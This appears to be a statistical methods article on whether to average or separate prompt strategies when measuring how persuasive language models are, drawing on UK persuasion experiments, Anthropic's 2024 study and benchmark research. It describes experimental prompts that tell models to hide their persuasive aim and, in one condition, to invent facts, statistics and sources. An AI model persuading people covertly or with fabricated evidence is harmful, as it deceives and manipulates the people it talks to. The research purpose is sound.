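# Pooling or separating prompt strategies when measuring how persuasive language models are

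## How persuasion experiments work and where prompts enter

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers in political science, psychology and AI safety run experiments to measure how much these models can change what people believe or do, partly because cheap automated persuasion would be useful to campaigns, charities, scammers and governments. Before a model tries to persuade anyone, it needs a written instruction, called a prompt. The same model can do better or worse depending on whether the prompt asks it to argue from evidence, tell a story or simply be convincing. A study that tries several prompts therefore has several results for each model. Researchers can average them into one figure, report each one, or report only the strongest. These figures measure different things, so the ranking of the models can depend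 on which is reported.

### One experiment, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, whose design is typical of the field. Each participant passes a short writing test and receives a randomly chosen political issue. The participant rates their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explains their view in a text box. A computer then randomly assigns the participant to one of several groups. Some participants hold a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Some read a 200-word message written by a model. Others go into a control group with no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again.

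The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, after treatment, between the people the model tried to persuade and the control group. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 while the control group ends at 53. The persuasive effect is 9 points. The persuasion group moved 12 points, but it would have moved 3 of those without any persuasion. People reconsider when asked the same question twice, some try to give the answer they think the researcher wants, and those who began with an unusually extreme answer tend to move back towards the middle.

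Some studies report only the change in attitudes from before the conversation to after it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which examines whether it matters if people think a model is American or Chinese, reports average attitudes of 25.41 before the conversation and 35.78 after it. This rise of about 10 points may well be mostly persuasion, but the two averages alone cannot show how much of it is. The AI company Anthropic also subtracted first ratings from final ones in its 2024 study. Such figures are not directly comparable with effects measured against a control group.

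Control groups differ too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), control participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison also removes any effect of merely talking to a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) mostly used an unrelated video as the control.

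Random assignment already makes the groups alike on average, but the first rating makes the estimate of the effect more precise. People who start out in favour mostly end in favour, so an analysis that accounts for the first rating leaves less variation unexplained. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking the question twice improved precision without distorting the effect. Their evidence was six experiments on convenience samples, which is limited support for a practice that so many studies now follow.

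Randomly assigned groups can become less comparable if people drop out. In the UK experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, with some signs that dropout was higher in some conditions than in others. Hackenburg and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced each missing final rating with that person's first rating.

### Points, standard errors and intervals

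A percentage point is one step on a scale from 0 to 100. In the UK experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. The message moved them about 7 points, so the conversation moved them 41 percent further.

The meaning of a point depends on the type of outcome. On a rating scale, an effect of 9 points means the average rating shifted by 9 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, it means nine more yeses per hundred people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted signatures on real petitions. In its second experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 points. This effect can't be read as twice the size of a 10-point effect on an attitude scale.

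Even within one study, the choice of outcome measure can change how models rank. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions on a five-point scale and also converted the answers to a yes-or-no measure, counting any support as one and everything else as zero. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the yes-or-no measure (12.7 points to 11.7) but lower on the full scale.

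A gap of one point may be due to chance. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. For a difference between two group averages, it is roughly √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂), where s is the spread of individual answers (their standard deviation) and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With a spread of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 1.1 points. If first ratings correlate at 0.8 with final ones, adjusting for them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, reducing it to about 0.7 points.

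A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. On immigration, the four models that Chen and colleagues tested first raised support by 20.3 points on average, with a standard error of 0.9, so the interval runs from about 18.5 to 22.1.

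Testing several prompts reduces this precision because each prompt gets only part of the sample. If the earlier conversation group of 1,000 people is divided among four prompts, with 250 people each, the standard error for any one prompt against the same control group rises from 1.1 to about 1.8. The standard error for the difference between two prompts is about 2.2. Differences of 2 or 3 points between prompts would matter a good deal in practice, but they would be hard to distinguish from chance.

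Such intervals usually reflect how much an estimate could vary with a different sample of participants, but not with a different sample of prompts. Even a very narrow interval may therefore apply only to the particular instruction the researchers wrote.

### Strategies and wordings

This is one reason to use several prompts. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each conversation to one of eight strategies. They reasoned that models can react to minor changes in their instructions, that there are many persuasive techniques, and that the results should hold for more than one of them. Anthropic, which used four prompts, also reasoned that different models may do best under different instructions.

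Those reasons mix strategies with prompts. A strategy is an approach to persuasion, such as presenting evidence or telling stories, and a prompt is one particular wording of the instruction to use it. "Give the reader many facts and statistics" and "build your case on the best research" are two prompts for an evidence strategy, while "describe one person whom this policy would affect" is a prompt for a storytelling strategy. If an evidence prompt beats the story prompt by 3 points, evidence may be more persuasive than stories, or the story prompt may be badly written.

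Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that an experiment with one example per category has, in effect, a sample of one, however many people take part. They describe studies that gave contradictory results on whether jurors believe children less than adults. Most of these studies had used a single child and a single adult as witnesses. When Wells and two other researchers used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

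Suppose the effects of different wordings of one strategy vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a study compares two strategies using one wording of each, the choice of wording alone adds an error of about 2.8 points (√(2² + 2²)), which recruiting more participants will not reduce. Using five wordings of each strategy would reduce it to about 1.3 points.

It is hard to say whether 2 points is realistic, but *Flaw or Artifact* (2025) gives some reason to expect less. The paper tested seven models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, using 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to paraphrase came from rigid scoring that marked correct answers wrong when the model phrased them differently. Persuasion experiments use people's own ratings instead of an answer key, so this scoring error cannot arise, and any effect of wording beyond chance is real.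 The benchmark results therefore cannot replace measuring wording effects in persuasion experiments.

In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some conversations a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. Such a pool represents prompts in general better than any single prompt could, but strategy and wording vary together in it. Their second experiment compared eight named strategies, each a separate text added to a shared opening that told the model to win a signature without revealing its purpose. This design works well for comparing strategies if each text represents its strategy well.

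### Notation

τ(m, p) is the true persuasive effect of model m under prompt p, and τ̂(m, p) is an experiment's estimate of it. When τ̂(m, p) is reported alone, it is a separate estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders using effects of this kind, since the models were given an information prompt, which asks for many facts and much evidence. Earlier work had identified this prompt as the strongest.

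A pooled estimate combines several prompts. Its target is

τ̄(m; w) = Σ w(p) × τ(m, p),

where the sum runs over the prompts in the study and the weights w(p) add up to one. With four prompts and equal weights, each w(p) is a quarter. Chen and colleagues gave half their chatbot conversations a plain prompt, which told the model to persuade but not how, and half an information prompt. For their main comparison of models they combined the two.

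A best-prompt estimate has a different target:

τmax(m) = the largest τ(m, p) over the prompts in the study.

The most persuasive prompt may differ from model to model. When a prompt helps or hurts one model more than another, statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt.

The average effect in actual use also matters, but experiments rarely try to estimate it. This is τ̄(m; u), which replaces w(p) with u(p), the share of real use in which instruction p occurs. Weighting all instructions equally is also a choice. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) makes this point about surveys in which people judge profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose features vary at random. Most such studies treat every profile as equally common, although real profiles are not. When the paper's analysis used a more realistic distribution,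 some estimates changed substantially.

The realistic distribution of prompts for persuasion is mostly guesswork, and many of those prompts may contain no instruction to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday requests for information and advice with five models. Of 7,657 model replies, 7,654 contained at least one recognisable persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, labelled the techniques. The study did not measure changes in people's opinions, so it cannot show how persuasive such replies are. It does suggest that the average should include a prompt with no persuasive instruction, probably with a large weight.

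### Two invented models

Suppose that an experiment with four prompts, and with no sampling error for the moment, gives these effects in percentage points:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Equal-weight average | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

Which model is more persuasive depends on how the prompt is chosen. For someone who draws one of the four prompts at random, the models are equally persuasive on average, since both move people 9 points. For a campaign with a fixed script, only the column for that script matters. A is ahead by 3 points under prompt 2, for example, while B is ahead by 9 under prompt 4. For a safety team worried about a determined propagandist who can try all four prompts and keep the best, the last column is the relevant one, and there B is twice as persuasive as A.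 A is more persuasive under three of the four prompts, so it has a three-in-four chance of coming out ahead under a randomly drawn prompt. That count ignores the size of the differences, though, and B's one lead is as large as A's three leads combined.

A and B are tied, but either could have the higher average in real use, depending on the share of use, u, that resembles prompt 4. B's average is 6 + 12u, which exceeds A's 9 only when u is above 25 percent. B averages 6.6 if u is 5 percent and 13.2 if u is 60 percent.

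The tie also depends on which prompts the researchers chose to include. If they add a fifth prompt under which B scores 6 and A scores 9, B's equal-weight average falls to 8.4. If they instead add a second wording of prompt 4's strategy, and B again scores 18 and A scores 9, B's average rises to 10.8, though neither model has changed. A researcher who writes three versions of one strategy and one of each of the others gives that strategy extra weight, perhaps without meaning to.

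An average across test materials can hide large differences between them. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, calls reporting only that average "never sufficient", and reanalyses a psychology experiment that shows why. Participants chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. For the Black people in the photographs, pose made almost no difference on average: participants chose them 23 percent of the time in one pose and 22 percent in the other. But the choice rate for each person shifted by an average of 12.7 points, up for some and down for others. Some of that variation is chance, but about half the individual shifts were statistically significant.

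Sampling error also makes it harder to compare A and B. With 250 people for each model and prompt, and the same spread of 25 points, A's 3-point lead under prompt 1 has a 95 percent interval from about −1.4 to 7.4, so the data are compatible with B being slightly better. The same is true for prompts 2 and 3. B's 9-point lead under prompt 4 is clear, with an interval from 4.6 to 13.4. The researchers could estimate A's lead across the first three prompts at 3 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5, entirely above zero, but only if they had planned from the start to group those prompts.

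## Averaging over prompts

### Anthropic's four prompts

The 2024 study by Anthropic is an early example of pooling. The company wanted to know whether its newer and larger models wrote more persuasive arguments than its older and smaller ones, so it tested five of them, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus. The researchers picked 28 policy topics on which they expected opinions to be soft, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, which made 56 claims. The models argued for these claims in about 250 words, under four prompts:

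- The compelling-case prompt asked for an argument that would convince someone undecided, sceptical or even opposed.
- The role-playing prompt told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and mix appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
- The logical-reasoning prompt asked the model to justify the position with convincing logic.
- The deceptive prompt left the model free to invent facts, statistics and sources.

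Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument. Anthropic averaged the three changes in rating to score the argument, then averaged over all the claims and prompts to score the model.

Within each size class, the newer models scored higher, and Claude 3 Opus scored highest of all, close to the human writers in the study. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, and logic and evidence, even false evidence, worked better than rhetoric and emotion, though the pattern varied from model to model. Anthropic gives the results by prompt in a chart and a short paragraph among the study's limitations, and its headline ranking uses only the average across prompts. It also published the arguments and scores, so anyone can calculate separate estimates for each prompt.

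Estimates for a single prompt would be fairly noisy. If each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt, its average is based on 672 ratings, but its result under any one prompt is based on only 168. Most participants moved by one point or not at all. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error is 0.04 for a model's average and 0.08 for its result under one prompt. Two prompts for the same model would have to differ by about 0.2 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

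Instead of using a control group for the policy claims, the study had some participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their opinions barely moved, which is some evidence that participants weren't answering carelessly. But people may well reconsider a half-formed view on space ethics when asked about it twice, which they have little reason to do with the freezing point of water.

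### The case for averaging

The usual argument for averaging starts from the premise that no prompt is the correct one, and the result of a single-prompt study can depend heavily on which prompt it uses. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Public leaderboards score such models with one prompt per task, and most of the six models' published scores were above the median for the prompts in the study. By giving one model its best prompts and the others their worst, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could put any of the six in first place, including the one that normally came last. An honest leaderboard would not do this, but in a milder, more plausible case, one model rose from fifth to third when it had its best prompts and the others had their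 default ones.

Nobody knows which instruction a propagandist will use. That is a good reason to test several prompts, but a weaker reason to give them equal weight, because it doesn't mean that "invent your sources" is as common as "make a good case". One prompt may also suit a particular question better than the others. The plain prompt, for example, is the obvious choice for measuring how persuasive a model is when its user makes no special effort.

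Averaging also gives a less noisy estimate than each prompt does separately. But an average over four prompts with 250 people each has no less error from sampling people than one prompt tested on all 1,000. Using more prompts instead reduces the error from happening to pick an unusually good or bad instruction.

The remaining premise is that every model gets the same instructions and nobody tunes them for a favourite. Defining the average in advance also leaves researchers less freedom to report a flattering result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that evaluations designed to average over choices such as the prompt and the judging model reduce the room for gaming a benchmark by about 43 percent. Identical instructions can still favour one model. If the researchers drafted all four prompts while trying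 them out on Claude, the average will include Claude's advantage, and adding more prompts drafted in the same way won't remove it.

### What an average can hide

An average may match no actual user's effect. Model B in the earlier example averaged 9 points, but three kinds of prompt had effects of 6 points and one had an effect of 18. This matters less when estimating the total effect of many users. If a quarter of users write each kind of prompt, and each user reaches the same number of people, the average still gives the right total.

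The average also depends on which prompts the study includes. Adding one to a study that has K of them changes the average by

(effect under the new prompt − old average) / (K + 1).

Including a bad prompt in the average harms comparisons between studies more than comparisons within one study. Suppose two models average 10 and 8 points over four prompts, and the researchers add a fifth prompt under which neither model persuades anyone. The averages fall to 8 and 6.4. The first model still ranks higher because the new prompt fails equally for both, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and neither new average is comparable with results from an earlier study that used only the original four prompts.

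I think the most serious objection to Anthropic's particular average would concern its mixture of honest and deceptive instructions.

 

A quarter of the arguments behind each model's score came from a prompt that permitted fabrication. If prompt 4 in the earlier example were such a prompt, model B would tie with model A only because of lies. A model that declines to invent statistics may also do worse under the deceptive prompt, and its lower average would then look like a lack of persuasive ability. Reporting one average for the honest prompts and a separate figure for the deceptive one would avoid both problems.

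### Equal, precision and usage weights

Equal weights are simple and treat every model alike. Precision weights are proportional to one over each prompt's squared standard error, so better-measured prompts count for more and the average has the smallest possible standard error. A study gets roughly the same result if it pools all of a model's participants and ignores which prompt each conversation used. Usage weights match each prompt's share of real use.

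Suppose two models are equally persuasive, at 6 points under a plain prompt and 12 under an information prompt. The study happens to assign model C 1,000 people under the plain prompt and 250 under the information prompt, and does the reverse for model D. Individual answers have a spread of 25 points. Leaving out the control group's error, the expected averages are as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

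| Weights | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.0 (0.88) | 9.0 (0.88) |
| Precision | 7.2 (0.71) | 10.8 (0.71) |
| Usage, if 90 percent of use is plain | 6.6 (0.73) | 6.6 (1.43) |

Precision weights create a gap of 3.6 points between two identical models. Their smaller standard error does not fix this, because the two figures estimate effects for different mixtures of prompts. If all the prompts had the same effect, every set of weights would estimate the same quantity, and precision weights would be the best choice. But researchers usually test several strategies because they expect the effects to differ.

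Usage weights require figures that hardly anyone has, and they make some designs inefficient. Model D's standard error is 1.43 because the study assigned most of its participants to the prompt with the smallest weight. If researchers know the usage shares in advance and answers vary about equally under each prompt, assigning participants in the same proportions gives the most precise result. Without good usage data, equal weights fixed in advance are a reasonable default, reported with the separate estimates so that readers can apply their own weights.

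### Maximum, average and quantile scores

Researchers who build benchmarks for language models have faced the same choice. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested up to 16 open models on 25 tasks, with well over a hundred wordings of the instructions for each task. In 15 of the tasks, they found at least one pair of wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. They argue that the way scores are summarized across wordings should depend on the purpose. A developer building one fixed instruction into a product should compare models by their maximum score, while a company presenting a new model should report the average, which shows how well the model handles different phrasings.

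A model's maximum score across prompts can be much higher than its average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first with a maximum score of 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. For Falcon this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

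The combined score doesn't work well for persuasion, because persuasive effects are usually a small part of the scale, whereas accuracies can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Model B, with a maximum of 0.18 and an average of 0.09, would score 0.18 × 0.91, or 0.16. That is almost its maximum, even though the model does only a third as well under the other three prompts.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, prefer to estimate the whole distribution of scores over a large set of prompts. They use the median to represent typical performance, and read the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve and the 5th as the low end for a user with no such skill. Testing 100 prompts on every question would take a lot of computation, so their method tests a small fraction of the combinations and predicts the rest. The predictions come from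 a statistical model used in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how good the prompt is and how hard the question is. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method accurately estimated the distribution over 100 prompts with about as much testing as two prompts would normally need.

Percentiles add little to a persuasion study with only four prompts, because under the definition Polo and colleagues use, the 95th percentile is the highest of the four results and the 5th is the lowest. Even with 100 prompts, whether the 95th percentile shows what an expert would achieve depends on the set, since a skilled propagandist could write a better prompt than any in it.

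Scores for the worst prompts also need careful interpretation. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to 11 wordings of each user request with GPT-4's answers. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29 percent, with 9 percent for the worst wordings and 55 percent for the best. The researchers picked the worst and best wordings separately for each request, so no single way of phrasing requests would necessarily produce either figure.

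### A fixed list or a sample of prompts

All of these summaries describe results for the tested prompts only, but readers usually want to know how the models behave in general. "Model A is more persuasive than model B" sounds like a general claim, and whether an average supports it depends on how one regards the prompts.

Suppose a study tests K prompts on n people each. Each prompt's true effect is an overall average plus a deviation specific to that prompt. These deviations have standard deviation t, and individual answers vary around their prompt's average with standard deviation s.

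If the K prompts are the only ones of interest, their deviations are part of what the study wants to measure. They contribute no error. Only the choice of people does, and with Kn people in total the variance of the average is

s²/(Kn).

If the prompts are a random sample from a much larger set, and the target is the average over that set, a new study would draw different prompts with different deviations. Averaging K independent deviations leaves a variance of t²/K, so the total is

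t²/K + s²/(Kn).

Recruiting more people shrinks the last term but doesn't change t²/K. With four prompts and t equal to 1 point, the standard error can't fall below √(1/4), or 0.5 points, however many people take part. The table uses these values and a spread of 25 points, and again leaves out the control group's error. Its last column shows how often an ordinary 95 percent interval, which treats the list of prompts as fixed, would contain the average over the larger set of prompts.

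| People per prompt | Standard error, fixed list | Standard error, sample of prompts | Intervals containing the wider average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 62% |
| 25,000 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 24% |

The largest study is the most misleading if readers assume its interval covers prompts in general. Messing found the same pattern in simulated benchmarks, where ordinary intervals missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew.

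A pooled estimate is therefore more precise with many prompts and few people per prompt. With 1,000 people and the same t and s, the standard error is 1.27 points for one prompt, 0.94 for four, 0.82 for 20 and 0.80 for 100. Most of the gain comes from the first few additional prompts. With 100 prompts, though, each prompt has only ten people, so the separate estimates are too imprecise to be useful.

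Comparisons between models are easier. If a prompt is 2 points better than average for every model, its advantage cancels when both models use it. Only the model-specific part of the prompt's deviation remains. If the shared part makes up 80 percent of t² and both models use the same four prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is at least about 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 if each model had its own four random prompts.

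Generalizability theory, a branch of testing research, makes a similar distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, separates relative error, which can change how the things being scored rank, from absolute error, which also affects how high they score. A study can therefore rank two models reliably but be quite wrong about how many points either one moves people.

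### From words to messages to prompts

Psychologists of language ran into this problem with words. An experimenter might time people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. If the statistical test allows only for differences between people, the result may be due to the particular 40 words chosen. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", as R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* recounts.

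Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often such tests give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5 percent would give them at least half the time. But the stricter tests that Clark's critique encouraged were very conservative when the words differed little from each other, so they would miss real effects.

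Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs brought the argument to persuasion research in 1983. *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999) summarises their proposal, which was to include several messages of each type in a study and treat the differences among them as random variation. Morley proposed instead to keep running studies with one message each and combine them later. Jackson, O'Keefe and Jacobs (1988), in *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages*, replied that studies with many messages are more dependable and more efficient. Combining single-prompt studies has a further problem. The studies will probably also differ in their participants, issues and models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the prompt. Randomly assigning several prompts within one study makes it possible to isolate the prompt's effect.

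A language model writes a new message in every conversation, so an experiment with one prompt and 250 conversations has 250 messages. These messages meet Jackson and Jacobs's demand if the claim is about that prompt, but a claim about the model or the strategy would still be based on only one prompt.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that researchers across psychology treat participants as a random sample but rarely do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they also want to generalise over. He favours assuming by default that a result holds only in situations very like the one studied. In *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says he thinks even this can be too generous, because a pattern in a sample may be absent from the population it came from. An average over a fixed list of prompts therefore still needs an uncertainty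 interval, since the study tested those prompts on only some of the people it could have.

Treating prompts as fixed is sometimes appropriate. A charity that has written four scripts and will use no others, for example, should want the narrower interval. But anyone who uses that interval should mention the prompts when describing the result.

The problem with treating prompts as a random sample is that they almost never are one. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from a broader universe of common strategies and estimates how much of the variance they account for. This calculation is useful, but three families that researchers chose on purpose may all resemble one another, which would make t too small. Messing also requires prompts treated as random to be interchangeable versions of the same task, and Anthropic's four prompts, which include "use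 logic" and "make up your sources", hardly meet that requirement.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates t from the data instead of assuming it. In its simplest form, each person's answer is the sum of an overall average, a deviation for the prompt and a deviation for the person, and the model estimates how much each kind of deviation varies. Researchers can add levels for issues, or for interactions between prompts and language models. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends such models over the older practice of running separate tests across people and across words.

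Suppose four prompts, each tested on 250 people, have estimated effects of 12, 8, 7 and 9 points, and the control group is large enough to ignore. The average effect is 9 points, and the variance among the estimates is 4.7. Some of that variance is due to chance. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, each estimate has a sampling variance of 625/250, or 2.5. Subtracting this from 4.7 leaves an estimated variance of 2.2 for real differences between prompts, so t, their standard deviation, is about 1.5 points.

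The model then pulls each estimate towards the average, since an unusually high result is probably part luck. Each estimate keeps t²/(t² + 2.5) of its distance from the average, which here is 46 percent, so the estimate for the strongest prompt falls from 12 to 10.4. All four estimates would equal the average of 9 if t were zero, and they would hardly change if t were very large.

The average uses the same estimate of t, weighting each prompt in proportion to 1/(t² + its sampling variance). The weights are precision weights when prompts barely differ and approach equal weights when prompts differ a lot. For model C in the earlier table, a t of 3 points would change the weights from 80 and 20 percent to 54 and 46 percent.

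Four prompts are too few for this to work well. In the example, a 95 percent interval for t runs from zero to nearly 8 points, assuming normally distributed deviations. The interval for the average runs from about 7.5 to 10.5 for a fixed list of prompts but from 5.6 to 12.4 for prompts in general, partly because an estimate of variation based on four numbers is so uncertain. Generalising to other prompts requires testing more of them, perhaps 20 or more, or having reliable evidence from elsewhere about how much prompts differ.

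### How much does wording matter?

Benchmark research is the largest source of such evidence, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Mizrahi and colleagues found large effects from tiny edits. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in one type of instruction raised one model's average score by 46 percentage points and lowered a smaller model's score by 28, though both models were from the same family. But they tested small models from around 2023, and on many tasks they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

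*Flaw or Artifact* attributes much of the effect to this kind of grading. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompts under rigid scoring. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a harder science test, though, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of prompt still affected the rankings.

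The opposing evidence covers newer models and more kinds of prompt changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray punctuation, extra context and paraphrases to questions from standard benchmarks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. Under the most damaging word-level changes, such as typos, OpenAI's GPT-5 also lost about 9 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 6.

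Much of this disagreement arises because "prompt sensitivity" is used to mean different things. In *Brittlebench*, typos and stray quotation marks caused most of the loss in performance. Its fluent paraphrases are closest to what *Flaw or Artifact* tested, and even the most damaging type lowered average scores by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models. The eighth, GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy for models to follow, so these results could understate the effect of human rewording.

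Romanou and colleagues also measured variation in individual answers, whereas t, for an average persuasive effect, concerns the total. They attribute more than half of the variation in whether a model answers MMLU questions correctly to changes in the prompt. Messing found that prompt wording explained only 2.7 percent of the uncertainty in MMLU scores, with accuracy between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings. These findings can both be true because a new wording may turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, leaving the total about the same. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so their figure includes some of the model's own randomness. A prompt that does better on immigration and worse on taxes also adds error to the average persuasive effect, but testing more issues reduces that error.

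Grading also cannot explain all of the variation across prompts. Embedding models produce no written answers that a rigid scorer could misgrade, yet Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that the models' scores typically varied by 2 to 6 percent of the average across prompts, and by 30 to 45 percent in the worst cases. The models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

The evidence suggests that persuasiveness varies modestly between paraphrases of a prompt and more between strategies, though few persuasion studies have tried to measure how much two wordings of the same strategy differ. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a prompt to emphasise facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than a plain one, which would raise an effect of 8 points to about 10.

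A sensible design would treat the strategies as a fixed list, since researchers choose them deliberately and want to know about each one, and the wordings within each strategy as a sample. With four strategies, five wordings of each and 50 people per wording, a study needs only 1,000 people. If the effects of different wordings of the same strategy have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the overall average cannot fall below √(1/20), or 0.22 points, compared with 0.5 for one wording per strategy. Researchers could also estimate how much wording matters from 20 prompts instead of four.

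## Estimating each strategy separately

A campaign choosing between statistics and stories learns little from their average effect. It needs a separate estimate for each strategy, from a study that randomly assigned prompts and had enough participants for each one. The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to this.

### Eight prompts in the UK experiments

The three experiments covered 707 political issues. Their total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once, since 42,357 different people took part in at least one experiment. For nearly every persuasive conversation, a computer drew one of eight prompts with equal probability. All eight began by giving the model a position to argue for and telling it to hide its aim. The plain prompt then added only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven described an approach:

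- The information prompt told the model to lead with evidence, favour facts the person was unlikely to know and build a logical case.
- The debate prompt asked for many kinds of argument, such as appeals to history, authority or cost, and for rebuttals of any objection.
- The norms prompt told the model to show that similar or respected people supported the position.
- The storytelling prompt asked for emotional stories about someone the model had supposedly met online.
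- The moral-reframing prompt told the model to find out the person's moral values and present the position as serving them.
- The deep-canvassing prompt, which borrows a technique from doorstep campaigning, told the model to ask questions and listen before arguing.
- The mega prompt described the other strategies and let the model mix them.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the final attitudes of people under each of these seven prompts with those of people under the plain prompt, adjusting for each person's first rating. They did this separately for four sets of conversations, two of which came from the first experiment. They then averaged the four results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The table shows the gain over the plain prompt in percentage points.

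| Prompt | Experiment 1, first conversation | Experiment 1, second conversation | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.41 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
| Mega | 1.29 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| Debate | 1.97 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Norms | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
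| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 |

For the information prompt, the four standard errors are 0.48, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.47. The second conversation has the smallest, so it gets the most weight, about a third. The average gain over the plain prompt is 2.29 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.84 to 2.75. Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved people 10.60 points and the plain prompt 8.34, so the information prompt moved them 27 percent more. Those two figures differ by 2.26 points rather than 2.29 because the researchers averaged each separately, with slightly different weights.

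Each average in the last column has a standard error of about 0.23 points. The groups are of similar size, so the difference between any two of the seven prompts has roughly the same standard error. The information prompt's lead of 0.92 points over the mega prompt is therefore clear. The mega prompt's lead of 0.11 over the debate prompt could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the mega prompt is second best. Norms and storytelling did about as well as the plain prompt on average, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did clearly worse.

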